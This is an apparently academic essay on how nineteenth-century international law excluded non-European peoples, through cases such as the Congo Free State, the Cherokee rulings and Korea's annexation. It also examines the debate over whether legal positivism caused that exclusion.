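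On 31 January 1885 the American delegate, John Kasson, told the conference that international law was moving towards recognising the right of native tribes to dispose freely of themselves and of their hereditary territory. He said his government would gladly accept a rule requiring the voluntary consent of the people whose country a power was taking, except where they had provoked the aggression. He also wanted the signatories to remain free to examine whether an occupation was just before they recognised it. The German chairman replied that Kasson's first point touched on delicate questions on which the conference hesitated to express an opinion. The conference recorded Kasson's views in the minutes but adopted no rule on native consent.

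Westlake defended this outcome in 1894. He made the practical objection that Kasson's rule would leave almost any treaty with an African people open to challenge. A rival could ask whether the people's customs allowed land to be ceded at all, whether the chief or the elders had the power to do it, and whether they had used the right formalities. European powers would then fight over the answers, and the Africans would suffer from the fighting.

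Westlake also thought that international society was too weak to protect outsiders by law. A state can protect foreigners, or forbid cruelty to animals, because it has courts and police. In international society, each state has to enforce the rules itself, and Westlake feared that rules for the benefit of outsiders would either be forgotten or become pretexts for seizing territory. So he left the treatment of "uncivilised" natives to the conscience of the state that ruled them. He did not deny that they had moral rights, and he thought a power could object to another's acquisition of territory if it involved great inhumanity.

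Westlake's test of civilisation was whether a people had a government that could protect Europeans living among them and keep order among its own population. The Asian empires passed, so he thought others could acquire their territory only by cession or conquest. He thought most African and American peoples failed the test.

He resolved the puzzle about treaties by arguing that people can cede only what they understand. A farming people that knew property in land could sell land, and a later colonial government ought to respect the sale. If the buyer was a foreigner, his own state could even insist on that respect as a legal claim. But a people with no experience of European government could not cede the power to establish one, because "a stream cannot rise higher than its source". A treaty with them was useful as evidence that the Europeans had behaved humanely, but the title to sovereignty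 had to come from occupation under rules that the members had agreed on.

Westlake compared two British treaties. In September 1890 an agent of the British South Africa Company got Umtasa, who ruled in the Manica highlands between modern Zimbabwe and Mozambique, to sign away the exclusive right to run banks, mint coins, build tramways and docks, and supply electricity and telephones. Westlake dismissed this as jargon to which Umtasa could not have given intelligent consent. He approved of the treaty that the Makololo chiefs had made with a British consul near Lake Nyasa a year earlier, because he thought the chiefs could understand its terms. Both sides promised peace, British subjects could trade and own property under local law, and the chiefs promised not to cede territory to any other power without Britain's consent.

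The Makololo treaty was fairer, but Westlake praised it partly because it prepared the ground for British sovereignty, which the chiefs had not agreed to. Britain and Portugal later divided Umtasa's country, and the division did not depend on the treaty being valid.

If someone cannot understand a sale, the buyer usually gets nothing. Vitoria had reasoned this way about children, who can own property that their guardians do not own. Westlake concluded nearly the opposite, that because an unrecognised ruler could not cede sovereignty, Europeans could acquire it without asking him.

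His justification was that somebody had to govern. Europeans would keep coming for land, minerals, trade and sport, and even keeping them out would require a government on the spot. This argument has some force, because ungoverned traders and prospectors did a great deal of harm. But the people he wanted to control were the subjects of European states, and a state's difficulty in controlling its own people abroad seems a poor reason for giving it the country they have gone to. Britain already tried its subjects in China before its own consular courts without claiming sovereignty over China.

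Oppenheim reached much the same conclusion with less argument. He held that a state acquired land ceded by a native chief through occupation, not cession, and that agreements with natives had "a moral value only". When a chief accepted a protectorate, the treaty served to keep other powers out until the protecting state was ready to occupy the country.

### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium wanted a colony, but his parliament did not want to pay for one. From 1879 the explorer Henry Morton Stanley worked for him in the Congo basin, building stations and collecting treaties. Stanley later wrote that more than 450 chiefs had signed. In a treaty of April 1884, the chiefs of Ngombi and Mafela gave up sovereignty over their territories for ever and promised labour for any works or expeditions the buyer might undertake. In return, each chief was to receive a present of cloth when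 he signed and one piece of cloth a month.

The buyer was the International Association of the Congo, a private body that Leopold controlled. It told the United States that "legitimate sovereigns" in the region had ceded territory to it, and on 22 April 1884 the American government recognised its flag as that of a friendly government. Germany followed in November, Britain in December, and most of the other powers before the Berlin conference ended. Leopold took the title of sovereign of the Congo Free State in 1885, and Oppenheim counted the state as a member of the family of nations from then on.

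In early 1885 the Association had a chain of stations along the river but governed very little of the territory it claimed. By the ordinary tests of statehood, it is hard to see what state the powers could have been acknowledging. The German jurist Heinrich Geffcken doubted whether the new state could claim sovereignty over more than two million square kilometres, parts of which nobody working for it had explored. The constitutive theory explains the case better, because recognition gave the Association a legal personality that its control of the territory hardly justified. A supporter of the declaratory theory would have to say that the powers recognised it too early, and that it became a state later, if it ever did.

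The Association treated the chiefs as sovereigns when it needed them to cede their territories. After that, neither they nor their peoples had any claim in international law against the new state.

The powers had undertaken in the Berlin act to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" and to care for their well-being. Leopold's government declared that vacant land belonged to the state, and in the early 1890s it reserved most of the ivory and wild rubber for itself and its concession companies. Its agents took hostages, flogged and killed to force villagers to collect rubber. Nobody had taken a census, so the death toll is very uncertain, but many historians think the population fell by millions.

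Under Oppenheim's doctrine of nationality, international law offered these villagers little. They were subjects of the Free State, so only Leopold's government could bring a claim on their behalf. When one of his officers hanged Charles Stokes, an Irish trader, after an irregular trial in 1895, Britain protested and the Free State paid Britain 150,000 francs. The Free State paid another 100,000 to Germany, in whose colony Stokes had been based.

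The British consul Roger Casement published a report on the atrocities in the Congo Free State in 1904, and a commission appointed by Leopold largely confirmed it. Belgium annexed the Congo in November 1908, took over the Free State's debts and set aside 50 million francs for Leopold in gratitude for his sacrifices. Britain withheld recognition of the transfer until 1913, partly to press for reforms. A foreign government was thus using recognition to help people who had no standing of their own. Oppenheim recorded that the Free State had lost its membership of the family of nations by merging into Belgium.

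### The Cherokee and the Supreme Court

Oppenheim mentioned one exception to discretion, saying that the United States applied international law to its relations with American Indians as far as possible. This was out of date by 1912, since Congress had ended treaty-making with Indian nations in 1871. But the Supreme Court had earlier tried to give these nations a legal position somewhere between a foreign state and no state at all.

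In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), one side claimed land in Illinois through private purchases from Indian nations in the 1770s, and the other had bought it from the United States. Chief Justice Marshall ruled for the buyer from the United States. He explained that the European powers, to avoid fighting one another, had agreed that only the discoverer of a country could acquire land from its inhabitants. The Indians kept a right to live on their land and use it as they chose, but they could sell it only to the discovering power or its successor. Marshall conceded that turning the discovery of an inhabited country into a conquest was an extravagant pretension, but he thought a court could not question it because so many land titles depended on it by then.

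Georgia then extended its laws over the Cherokee, who had a written constitution, their own courts and treaties with the United States. They asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia. The US Constitution let the court hear the case only if the Cherokee were a foreign state. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Marshall accepted that they were a distinct political society, able to govern themselves. But he called the Indian nations "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to that of a ward to a guardian. He held that the court had no jurisdiction. Two justices dissented, arguing that a nation that had made treaties and governed itself was a foreign state even if it depended on a stronger neighbour.

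The question returned to the Supreme Court the next year in the case of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living in Cherokee country without a state licence. Georgia denied that the court could review the conviction and sent no lawyer to argue the case. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall held that the court could hear the appeal, because it involved federal treaties and laws, and that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. He now said that discovery had settled the relations of Europeans with one another and could not take away the rights of people already in possession. He also cited Vattel's view that a weak state does not cease to be a state by accepting a stronger one's protection.

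So the Cherokee had rights that a court would uphold, at least when an American citizen brought the case. But Georgia ignored the judgment, and President Jackson's government did not enforce it. Worcester stayed in prison until the governor pardoned him in 1833. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee without authority from their government signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the east, and the Senate approved it. Soldiers drove most of the nation west in 1838, and perhaps four thousand people died.

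The court's position also rested entirely on American law. As both guardian and lawmaker, the United States could change the terms of the guardianship, and the Cherokee had no international body to which they could appeal.

### Two arbitrations in the 1920s

In 1926 an arbitral tribunal considered a British claim against the United States on behalf of Cayuga Indians living in Canada. The Cayuga nation had sold land to New York in the eighteenth century in return for yearly payments. Part of the nation moved to Canada, and after the War of 1812 New York paid only those who had remained. The tribunal held that an Indian tribe "is not a legal unit of international law" and that it existed in law only so far as the law of the country where it lived recognised it. Britain could bring the claim because the Canadian Cayugas were British nationals.

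The tribunal nevertheless awarded $100,000 for their benefit, relying on a provision about Indians in the peace treaty of 1814 and on general principles of justice. They received the money without the tribunal accepting that they had been wronged as a nation. Relying on Britain had drawbacks. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga chief, had gone to Geneva to complain about Canada to the League of Nations, the organisation of states founded after the First World War. British diplomats helped keep the complaint off the League's agenda.

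In the *Island of Palmas* case (1928), the Netherlands and the United States disputed a small inhabited island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The United States claimed title through Spain, which it said had discovered the island. The Netherlands relied on agreements that the Dutch East India Company had made with local princes from 1677 onwards. The Swiss arbitrator, Max Huber, held that agreements with rulers outside the community of nations were not treaties in the sense of international law. He regarded them as a way of organising a colony while leaving its people some self-government. But he held that the law still had to take them into account as facts, and they helped to show that the Netherlands had long exercised authority over the island. He awarded the island to the Netherlands.

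Huber's explanation is clearer than Westlake's because Huber used the agreements only as evidence of Dutch authority. But an agreement with a prince who had no rights to cede is good evidence of authority over him only if he can fairly be assumed to have been a subordinate already. In the seventeenth century the company's directors could hardly have assumed this everywhere they traded, and their own lawyer, Grotius, had defended Asian rulers as sovereigns.

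### Korea's treaties

Korea had far more extensive relations with the powers than Umtasa or the Cayugas. In an 1876 treaty, Japan declared it an independent state with the same sovereign rights as Japan. The United States, Britain, Germany, Russia, Italy and France made treaties with it over the next ten years. In their 1882 treaty, the United States and Korea each promised to use their good offices if a third power treated the other unjustly or oppressively. In February 1904, at the start of its war with Russia, Japan guaranteed Korea's independence and territorial integrity.

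In November 1905, the Japanese statesman Itō Hirobumi pressed the Korean ministers to accept a treaty making Korea a protectorate, while Japanese soldiers were in the streets around the palace. Five of the eight ministers agreed. Emperor Gojong never ratified the treaty and sent appeals abroad, but Japan now controlled Korea's foreign relations. The American government did not offer its good offices and withdrew its legation within weeks. Britain had already accepted Japan's control of Korea when it renewed its alliance with Japan that summer.

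Gojong sent three envoys to the Hague Peace Conference in 1907. The conference did not admit them because Japan conducted Korea's foreign affairs, under an arrangement whose validity the envoys had come to dispute. Japan forced Gojong to abdicate in July and disbanded the Korean army soon afterwards. On 22 August 1910 the Korean prime minister signed a treaty of annexation with the Japanese resident-general.

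Oppenheim, who regarded the annexation of Korea as a voluntary merger, also listed it among cessions that resulted from peaceable negotiations. This was formally correct, since the emperor ceded his sovereignty by treaty. But by 1910 Japan controlled Korea's diplomacy and had taken over most of its internal administration, so it was in effect negotiating with officials who depended on it. Oppenheim described protectorates over states of this kind as the first step to annexation. He also noted that other powers that had recognised such a protectorate had no right to interfere if the protector annexed the country.

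Jurists usually accepted treaties that a victor had forced on a defeated state, but not treaties obtained by threatening the negotiators themselves. The French jurist Francis Rey argued in 1906 that the 1905 treaty making Korea a Japanese protectorate was void, partly because Korea's negotiators had been threatened. If he was right, the annexation of 1910 also had a very weak legal basis. Japan and South Korea agreed in 1965 that the treaties of 1910 and earlier were "already null and void", but did not settle when they had become void.

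The powers lost little from Japan's annexation of Korea. According to a Japanese declaration that Oppenheim reprints, Korea's treaties lapsed, but Japan would keep the existing customs duties for ten years and respect foreigners' legally acquired rights. Foreign consular courts could finish the cases already before them.

Full membership might not have saved Korea either. Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, and Britain annexed the Orange Free State and the South African Republic in 1900. Oppenheim accepted that all these conquests gave good title. Korea had more access to diplomacy than an unrecognised people, but before 1914 no state had a legal guarantee of survival unless others had given it one by treaty.

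### What restrained governments anyway?

Most of these jurists thought that morality should govern where law did not. Many described colonial rule as a trust for the benefit of the colonised. *The Question of Aborigines in the Law of Nations* describes a special regime by which the colonising state was to fit "aborigines" for civilisation and open their land's resources to the civilised world. It also treats each state's conduct towards them as a concern of all nations. Critics such as Casement appealed to these ideas as a standard. But the colonising state usually judged its own performance as trustee, and it had a large interest in the resources.

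Rivalry between the powers often did more to protect a country. Britain and France both wanted a buffer between Burma and Indochina, and in 1896 they agreed to keep their troops out of central Siam. Siam remained independent, though it ceded large outlying territories to both. In 1906 the powers recognised the independence and integrity of Morocco, largely because Germany did not want France to have it. France settled the quarrel in 1911 by giving Germany part of its territory in central Africa, and made Morocco a protectorate the next year.

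Abyssinia was protected partly by its own army. In 1889 it signed a treaty that Italy interpreted as creating a protectorate. Abyssinia rejected that interpretation, defeated the Italians at Adwa in 1896 and kept its independence.

Oppenheim thought that if a state treated its own subjects with a cruelty that "would stagger humanity", public opinion elsewhere would call on the powers to intervene. This happened to some extent over the Congo, but it took years and depended on missionaries and journalists getting the evidence out. Massacres of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire between 1894 and 1896 caused outrage in Europe, and the powers demanded reforms but did not send troops. The American secretary of state, John Hay, protested in 1902 about the treatment of Jews in Romania, but most of them remained without citizenship.

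Treaties went furthest, because states that signed them accepted legal duties about how to treat people. Oppenheim names three general treaties against the slave trade. In the first, signed in London in 1841, five powers agreed to treat the trade as piracy and to let one another's warships search suspected slavers. Under *Le Louis*, such searches were unlawful without this kind of consent. France signed the treaty but refused to ratify it. In the Berlin act of 1885, the signatories promised not to let their territories in the Congo basin be used as a market or a route for slaves. The Brussels act of 1890 was much more detailed, with rules on searching small ships off East Africa and on importing firearms, though France again rejected the provisions on search.

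These treaties helped free captives, but they gave the captives no claim of their own. If a signatory ignored its promise, only another signatory could complain. None of the three abolished slavery itself, as Oppenheim points out. The Brussels act, whose signatories included the Congo Free State, also gave colonial governments a new justification for expanding. Its first article describes the most effective means of ending the slave trade in the African interior as the progressive organisation of administrative, judicial and military services in territories under the sovereignty or protectorate of civilized nations.

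## Was positivism the cause of the exclusion?

Between Vitoria's time and Oppenheim's, jurists moved from natural law to consent as the basis of international law, and peoples outside Europe lost most of the standing that legal theory had given them. In the 1950s and 1960s C.H. Alexandrowicz, a Polish-born historian who taught in India, Australia and England, made the fullest case that the first change caused the second. Historians have debated this ever since.

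### Treaties with Asian rulers

Alexandrowicz's evidence came mainly from treaties that European governments and trading companies made in Asia between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. His essays, collected in *The Law of Nations in Global History* (2016), cover subjects such as Mughal sovereignty and a Dutch treaty with Persia. He argued that Europeans and Asians could bind each other by treaty because they already belonged to one community under natural law. In his view, nineteenth-century jurists influenced by Hegel and by positivism turned this community into a club of European founders, who admitted other states by recognising them.

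In *Doctrinal Aspects of the Universality of the Law of Nations* (1961), C. H. Alexandrowicz traced the narrowing of the law of nations to a time before the nineteenth-century positivists. He thought it began in the second half of the eighteenth century, when some writers first described the European states as a legally organised community. But he insisted that a later change of doctrine could not cancel the standing Asian states already had.

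One of these treaties came before an international court. In the 1770s Portugal held the port of Daman on India's west coast, and the Marathas ruled the country around it. In a treaty of 1779 the Marathas promised Portugal villages with a revenue of 12,000 rupees a year in return for its friendship. They assigned the villages, in Dadra and Nagar-Aveli, by decrees of 1783 and 1785. Britain defeated the Marathas in 1818 and took over the land between the villages and the coast. That land later became part of independent India.

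In the summer of 1954 opponents of Portuguese rule overthrew Portugal's authority in the villages, and India stopped Portugal from crossing Indian territory to restore it. Portugal claimed a right of passage before the International Court of Justice (1960), relying partly on the 1779 treaty. India disputed the treaty's existence and meaning, and the two sides had no text that both accepted as authentic. The Court answered that an Indian treaty of that period should not be judged by procedures that developed only later, and that the Marathas themselves had treated the agreement as binding.

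This seems to support Alexandrowicz. The Maratha ruler, a non-Christian, had made a binding treaty with a European crown, although no European congress had admitted the Marathas to the family of nations. In the *Island of Palmas* case, Max Huber had refused to call such agreements treaties.

But the judgment is weaker evidence than it looks. India attacked the treaty's form and wording, and neither side had any reason to deny that the Marathas could make treaties, so the Court could take this for granted. The International Court of Justice was also unable to conclude that the treaty's language transferred sovereignty over the villages. Portugal had received a right to their revenue, and its sovereignty came later, because the British acquiesced in it. (The Court allowed passage for civilians and goods but not for troops or police, and held that India had broken no obligation.)

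The terms also show that the Marathas were stronger than Portugal in 1779. They granted Portugal an income under their own decrees and kept sovereignty. A century later, Europeans were writing the terms for African rulers. The Marathas lost their standing when a British army defeated them, almost ninety years before Oppenheim published his theory of recognition.

The English case *The Helena* (1801) is perhaps better evidence for Alexandrowicz's view. A former owner wanted to recover a ship that the Muslim government of Algiers had captured and sold. Sir William Scott, who later decided *Le Louis*, upheld the buyer's title. He said that the North African states had long been established governments with which Britain had regular treaties, and that he would not question their public acts merely because their ideas of justice differed from European ones.

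### Was the older law ever universal?

Wilhelm Grewe (1982), a jurist and former West German ambassador, accepts the evidence about Asian treaties but rejects most of what Alexandrowicz concluded from it. In *Vom europäischen zum universellen Völkerrecht* ("From European to Universal International Law"), he argues that the universal community existed mainly in the works of philosophers, while governments regarded the law of nations as primarily the law of Christian Europe and said so in the preambles of their great peace treaties.

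Colonial documents support him. In 1670 Charles II granted the Hudson's Bay Company lands not already possessed by his own subjects or those of another Christian prince or state, so possession by the Cree did not count. Grewe also cites the British government's instruction to Captain James Cook to claim islands no European had yet discovered. This example is less clear, because the same instructions told Cook to take possession of places on any southern continent with the consent of the natives.

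Grewe adds that natural law itself often favoured Christians. The Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez argued in the early seventeenth century that Christian princes had no special grounds for war beyond those that natural reason gave everyone. But he held that if a people wanted to become Christian and their king prevented them, Christian princes could fight on their behalf. He denied the Ottoman sultan a similar right to fight for a people who wanted to become Muslim, because he thought that keeping people from a religion other than Christianity did them no wrong.

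Grewe reverses Alexandrowicz's account of the nineteenth century. He thinks international law was expanding, first to the new American republics and then to Asian states, while "civilisation" replaced Christianity as the condition of membership. A state could acquire the institutions that others called civilised, so membership was open in principle. He compares the older community to a society of hereditary estates, and the newer one to a middle-class society that still weighted people's votes by class.

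Yet Grewe concedes much of what Alexandrowicz most wanted to show. He agrees that Indian states, Burma, Siam and Persia lost a legal position that Europeans had earlier respected, and that the idea of civilisation served to justify colonial rule. He treats the loss as a temporary stage in a general movement towards universality, but the Marathas never regained their state.

Some of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish between those to whom the law applied and the smaller group who enjoyed all its benefits. Before 1800 a European government could owe duties to a Maratha ruler without regarding him as a member of the European system. Alexandrowicz has good evidence that the law applied widely, and Grewe has good evidence that full membership was narrow. Neither shows that all peoples outside Europe had the same position, and Grewe contrasts the treaties in India with the seizure of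 land in America.

Jennifer Pitts, who edited Alexandrowicz's essays with David Armitage, accepts that the nineteenth century brought a narrowing. But she thinks European universalism was parochial from the start, because writers offered the world a law modelled on European states and then doubted whether others met its standards. Following Montesquieu, many eighteenth-century Europeans described Asian governments as despotisms without law or private property. The French scholar Abraham-Hyacinthe Anquetil-Duperron, who had lived in India, replied in 1778 with evidence of laws and property rights in the Ottoman Empire, Persia and India. A European could accept every principle of natural law and still exclude a country because he had false beliefs about how it was governed.

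### Did colonial rule shape the doctrine?

In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2004), Antony Anghie argues that jurists formed some of international law's central ideas, including sovereignty, while trying to justify European dealings with non-Europeans. The usual account is that Europeans worked out the law among themselves and later extended it to others. Anghie starts with Vitoria, who credited the Indians with reason and thereby made them subject to a supposedly universal duty to admit Spanish travellers and traders. On this reading, a people could lose its independence because natural law included it.

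The nineteenth-century positivists had a different difficulty. If sovereign states make the law, then China and Siam, which plainly governed themselves, should have been among its makers. Anghie thinks that jurists avoided this result by adding a second test, under which a state also had to belong to a society of civilised states to count fully. The idea of consent does not require this test, since China could consent to a treaty as well as Portugal could.

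Anghie's account explains protectorates, colonial title and the treatment of native treaties very well, but other parts of the law less well. Jurists argued about neutral cargoes because European merchants were losing them, and Jellinek started from German domestic law when he worked out how a state could bind itself. The recognition of new states has colonial origins, but it grew chiefly out of revolts by settlers, whose claim to be civilised hardly anyone in Europe disputed.

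In *German Idealism after Kant*, Robert Schütze (2022) criticizes a narrower point, Anghie's claim that British international lawyers took their positivism above all from John Austin. Schütze calls this "historical nonsense" because almost every British textbook of the later nineteenth century rejected Austin's definition of law. He seems to be right about the textbooks, but this doesn't undermine most of Anghie's argument. British jurists replaced Austin's definition with the idea of a law that grows out of a society of nations, and they used that idea to exclude outsiders.

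### Law from a shared conscience

Schütze mainly argues that Savigny and the German Historical School dominated nineteenth-century international legal thought. Savigny wrote in 1840 that a shared legal consciousness could develop among several peoples, as it does within one, and that it then created law between them. He thought it rested partly on kinship and mostly on common religious convictions, and he gave the Christian states of Europe as his chief example. In Savigny's view, states outside such a community owed each other only moral duties.

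This theory excludes most of the world without relying on anyone's consent. Heffter, whose textbook was the standard German treatise for decades, said that European international law applied only partly to non-Christian states, depending on how far one could expect them to reciprocate. Later writers replaced Christianity with civilisation or a common culture but kept the idea that the law could extend only as far as the shared conviction behind it.

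Martti Koskenniemi's *The Gentle Civilizer of Nations* (2001) describes how this outlook became the creed of a profession. In 1873 a group of liberal jurists founded the Institute of International Law, whose statute set it the aim of becoming the organ of the legal conscience of the civilised world. Its members wanted to reform the law as well as record it, and they often appealed to progress and morality when treaties and customs did not settle a question. Collins quotes Koskenniemi's remark that the century's doctrine contained "persistent strands of 'naturalism'".

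Richard Collins also explains how these jurists came to look like stricter positivists than they were. After the First World War, a new generation of lawyers asked why international law had not prevented it. Many, such as the Greek jurist Nicolas Politis, blamed their predecessors for deriving law from the changeable will of states. Collins thinks this was unfair, because the earlier jurists had wanted to restrain governments and thought that clear rules governments had accepted would do this better than disputed principles of reason.

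How positivist the nineteenth century looks depends partly on definitions. Savigny called the law that grew from shared conviction positive law, although no state had enacted it. Westlake traced international law to the common will of a society. Whether that will is described as tacit consent or shared conscience, the result for a people outside the society is much the same. But by 1908 Oppenheim was saying that no rule could come from reason alone, so doctrine did change by the end of the period.

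### Lorimer's natural law

James Lorimer, who taught the law of nature and nations at Edinburgh, is the clearest evidence that natural law did not guarantee inclusion. In *The Institutes of the Law of Nations* (1883), he defined his subject as the law of nature realised in the relations of separate nations. He complained that Wheaton accepted as law whatever custom or treaty had established, whether it was right or wrong. In *James Lorimer*, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice calls him "a natural lawyer amongst the positivists".

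Recognition was the foundation of Lorimer's system, and he based it on the principle that rights and duties come from the facts of natural life. He held that a state that exists and can perform a state's duties has a right to recognition, and that other states have a duty to give it. He thought that writers who treated recognition as a courtesy made the law depend on "mere human caprice". His doctrine is closer to the declaratory theory than to Oppenheim's, and it would have helped many states if he had applied it evenly.

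He used the same principle to justify his three grades of recognition, because he thought that peoples differed by nature. He assigned full recognition to the existing states of Europe and the independent states of the Americas, and partial recognition to Turkey, Persia, China, Siam, Japan and some others. He compared some unrecognised peoples to children, who had a right to guardianship but not to equality. He left it to physiologists to decide whether any race was congenitally incapable of governing itself, but held that any such race would have to remain under guardianship for ever. He suggested that the Turks might not belong to the progressive races.

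None of these conclusions depends on consent. Lorimer reached them by combining a natural-law principle with the racial theories of his time. Fitzmaurice reports, with some unease, that Lorimer even argued that conquest could be lawful if it increased the total amount of freedom.

Lorimer's account of Algiers was badly wrong on the facts. He claimed that European nations had never recognised the North African states, because a band of robbers is not a state, and that France had therefore broken no law by conquering Algeria in 1830. But England and France had made treaties with Algiers in the seventeenth century, and Scott had relied on such treaties in *The Helena*. If Lorimer had followed the positivist method and paid more attention to treaties and court decisions, he would have had to give Algiers more standing.

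Lorimer was also lenient towards Europe. He held that a personal despotism could not properly claim recognition, because one man's will is not the will of a nation. Applied strictly, this rule would have excluded Russia. Lorimer saw that strict application would commit the few states that met his standard to a crusade against all autocratic ones, and he left Russia in the first rank.

Lorimer did not think the ranking was permanent. He wrote that if Japan kept up its progress for another twenty years, it might be entitled to full recognition. He also asked whether nations should be judged by how closely they approached their own ideals rather than European ones. But he left each state to decide for itself whether another had earned recognition, and he admitted that a state could twist the facts and the law to suit its prejudices.

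A defender of Alexandrowicz might rightly reply that Lorimer was a latecomer whose natural law had little in common with Vitoria's. Vitoria attributed the Indians' apparent dullness to their upbringing, while Lorimer was much readier to look to race. But then it was their views of human differences that mattered, and a jurist could combine either view with natural law.

### Bluntschli and Fiore

Johann Caspar Bluntschli, a Swiss jurist who taught at Heidelberg, came out of the same historical tradition as Savigny but applied international law more widely. He thought that law grew with society and that nations were members of a higher unity of mankind. His code of international law (1868) therefore denied that the law belonged only to Christian or European nations and extended it to the whole earth.

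In his code of 1890, the Italian jurist Pasquale Fiore also treated individuals as subjects of international law, because he saw every human being as a person in a great society of mankind. His view included villagers in the Congo, whereas Oppenheim did not regard even a citizen of Belgium as a subject of international law.

Neither man concluded that every people had an equal right to govern itself, and under the law as they described it, a people could have legal protection and still lose its independence. Bluntschli held that colonists must not violently drive out the inhabitants of land that belonged to no state, and should settle with them peacefully. But he allowed the colonial state to extend its sovereignty over such land in order to spread civilisation. Fiore also accepted the occupation of land that he thought uncivilised peoples did not need.

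Fiore's countryman Pasquale Mancini taught that nationality was the foundation of international law and that every nation was entitled to independence. He was Italy's foreign minister in 1885, when Italian troops occupied Massawa on the Red Sea.

### Positivism as a claim to equality

Jurists from outside western Europe often found the doctrine of consent useful. Arnulf Becker Lorca's *Mestizo International Law* (2014) describes how lawyers from Latin America, Japan, the Ottoman Empire and elsewhere learned European international law and used it for their own governments' purposes. If law rests on what states have accepted, a small state facing a demand from a large one can ask for evidence that it accepted the rule. Natural law offered less security, because powerful governments often claimed that other states had a natural duty to trade with them.

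The Argentine diplomat Carlos Calvo used equality in this way in his treatise of 1868. European governments regularly threatened Latin American states on behalf of their own merchants and bondholders. Calvo replied that a foreigner doing business in Argentina could claim the same protection as an Argentine and no more, since European states would not have tolerated such interference from one another. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1907, Ruy Barbosa of Brazil opposed a plan for a world court in which only the great powers would always have a judge. The delegates could not agree on how to choose the judges, and the plan failed.

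Ottoman officials cited Article 7 of the Treaty of Paris against foreign consular jurisdiction, though with little success before the First World War. Their argument relied more on the treaty's text than on any theory about Turkish civilisation.

Japan was more successful. During its war with China in 1894–95, it sent the jurists Ariga Nagao and Takahashi Sakuye with its forces as legal advisers, and both later published books in European languages on how Japan had applied the laws of war. Ariga had to account for the massacre by Japanese soldiers at Port Arthur. In 1894 Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan, and they closed in 1899, well within Lorimer's twenty years.

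These jurists mostly sought equality for their own states. Calvo's arguments did not help the indigenous peoples whom the Argentine army conquered in Patagonia between 1878 and 1885. Japan showed that an Asian state could qualify for equality, then annexed Korea in 1910 by a treaty in proper form.

### Sorting the writers

If positivism caused the exclusion, writers who derived international law from nature should generally include everyone, and writers who exclude some peoples should generally be those who derived it from consent. The following table sorts ten of these writers.

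| Writer | Source of the law | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pufendorf (1672) | Nature | Every people |
| Phillimore (1854) | Divine and natural law, with custom and treaties | Every people, with exceptions where circumstances required |
| Lorimer (1883) | Nature | Three ranks, with full rights for Europe and the Americas |
| Ward (1795) | Religion and institutions | A separate law for each group of nations |
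| Heffter (1844) | Shared consciousness and reciprocal will | Christian Europe, and others in part |
| Bluntschli (1868) | History and the unity of mankind | The whole earth, though not equally |
| Fiore (1890) | Shared legal conscience | All human beings, though not equally |
| Martens (1789) | Treaties and custom | Modern Europe |
| Calvo (1868) | Mainly treaties and practice | Europe and the American republics as equals |
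| Oppenheim (1905) | Common consent | Recognised members, and others in part |

The prediction fails for Lorimer, and also for Ward and Heffter, who narrowed the law without making consent its only source. Ward published his argument in 1795, long before positivism was dominant, so positivism can't have been necessary for the exclusion. John Stuart Mill, who had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, is further evidence because his argument was moral. In 1859 he wrote that "barbarians have no rights as a nation", except to treatment that would prepare them to become one.

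The table still shows a difference between the groups, since no writer in the consent group extended international law to every people. Ten writers are a small sample, and historians have picked them out because they are interesting, but there is a reason to expect this pattern. A jurist who derives the law from nature has to explain why some people fall outside it. If he derives it from consent, he has to explain how it covers people who have not consented, or whose consent nobody has accepted. A custom protecting every self-governing community would have solved this second problem, but colonial powers had little reason to accept one.

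### What positivism added

Jurists who based the law on consent deprived outsiders of arguments they could otherwise have used. Even Lorimer held that recognised states owed peoples outside their circle forbearance and guardianship under the law of nature. Thomas Lawrence, who kept law and morality strictly apart, wrote in the 1890s that land that the family of nations did not possess was open to occupation, even if its inhabitants had some degree of civilisation and political organisation. He added that "the rights of the natives are moral, not legal."

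An excluded state could also use Lorimer's theory to argue that it was qualified and that others must therefore recognise it. Under Oppenheim's theory, evidence about the state's courts, schools or army might persuade the members to admit it, but would not oblige them to.

The positivist method also made exclusion easier to defend. Vitoria and Westlake had to argue about what native peoples could own or understand, and readers can see where their arguments are weak. Oppenheim could instead present the limits of the family of nations as a fact about what states had accepted. He asked writers on international law to keep their own ideas of morality, humanity and justice in the background. Collins is probably right that he did this to strengthen the law against governments, but it also meant that the members' decision about who counted did not receive the same scrutiny.

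It is harder to say how much protection outsiders lost. Spain conquered Mexico and Peru when natural law was the accepted theory, and the House of Lords acquitted Warren Hastings even though Burke had invoked the law of nations on behalf of Indian rulers. A better theory would probably not have saved the Congo from Leopold. But his critics had to argue within existing law, and in the 1900s they relied heavily on the Berlin act, a treaty that no Congolese ruler had signed.

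## What became of constitutive recognition after 1914?

Oppenheim died in 1919, while the collapse of the Russian, Austro-Hungarian and German empires was producing many new claimants to statehood. Governments often dealt with them as his theory allowed. In October 1920 Poland offered to recognise Latvia at once in return for a ninety-nine-year lease on a port. In 1922, when the United States was deciding whether to recognise Albania, the American secretary of commerce and people acting for Albania both linked the decision to oil concessions.

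Judges gave less weight to recognition. Czechoslovak courts dated their state from the revolution of 28 October 1918, not from the peace treaties, and in 1929 a German-Polish arbitral tribunal adopted the declaratory view. Russia, Sweden, France and others had recognised Finland in January 1918, but a committee of jurists advising the League of Nations held in 1920 that this did not prove Finland had become a state then, because its government could not assert itself throughout the country without foreign troops.

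Lauterpacht (1944), in *Recognition of States in International Law*, collected these cases and many others. By then he had become the editor of Oppenheim's treatise. He kept its rule that only recognition makes a state an international person, but added a legal duty to recognise, which Oppenheim had denied.

### Objections to the constitutive theory

Under the constitutive theory, if state A recognises C and state B does not, C is a legal person for A but not for B. The Chinese jurist Ti-chiang Chen, whose book on recognition appeared in 1951, thought this absurd because membership is a relation to a society as a whole, not to each member separately. The theory also allows two entities outside the society of states to make each other states through mutual recognition. In 1939 Manchukuo, which Japan had set up in Manchuria, recognised Slovakia, which depended on Germany.

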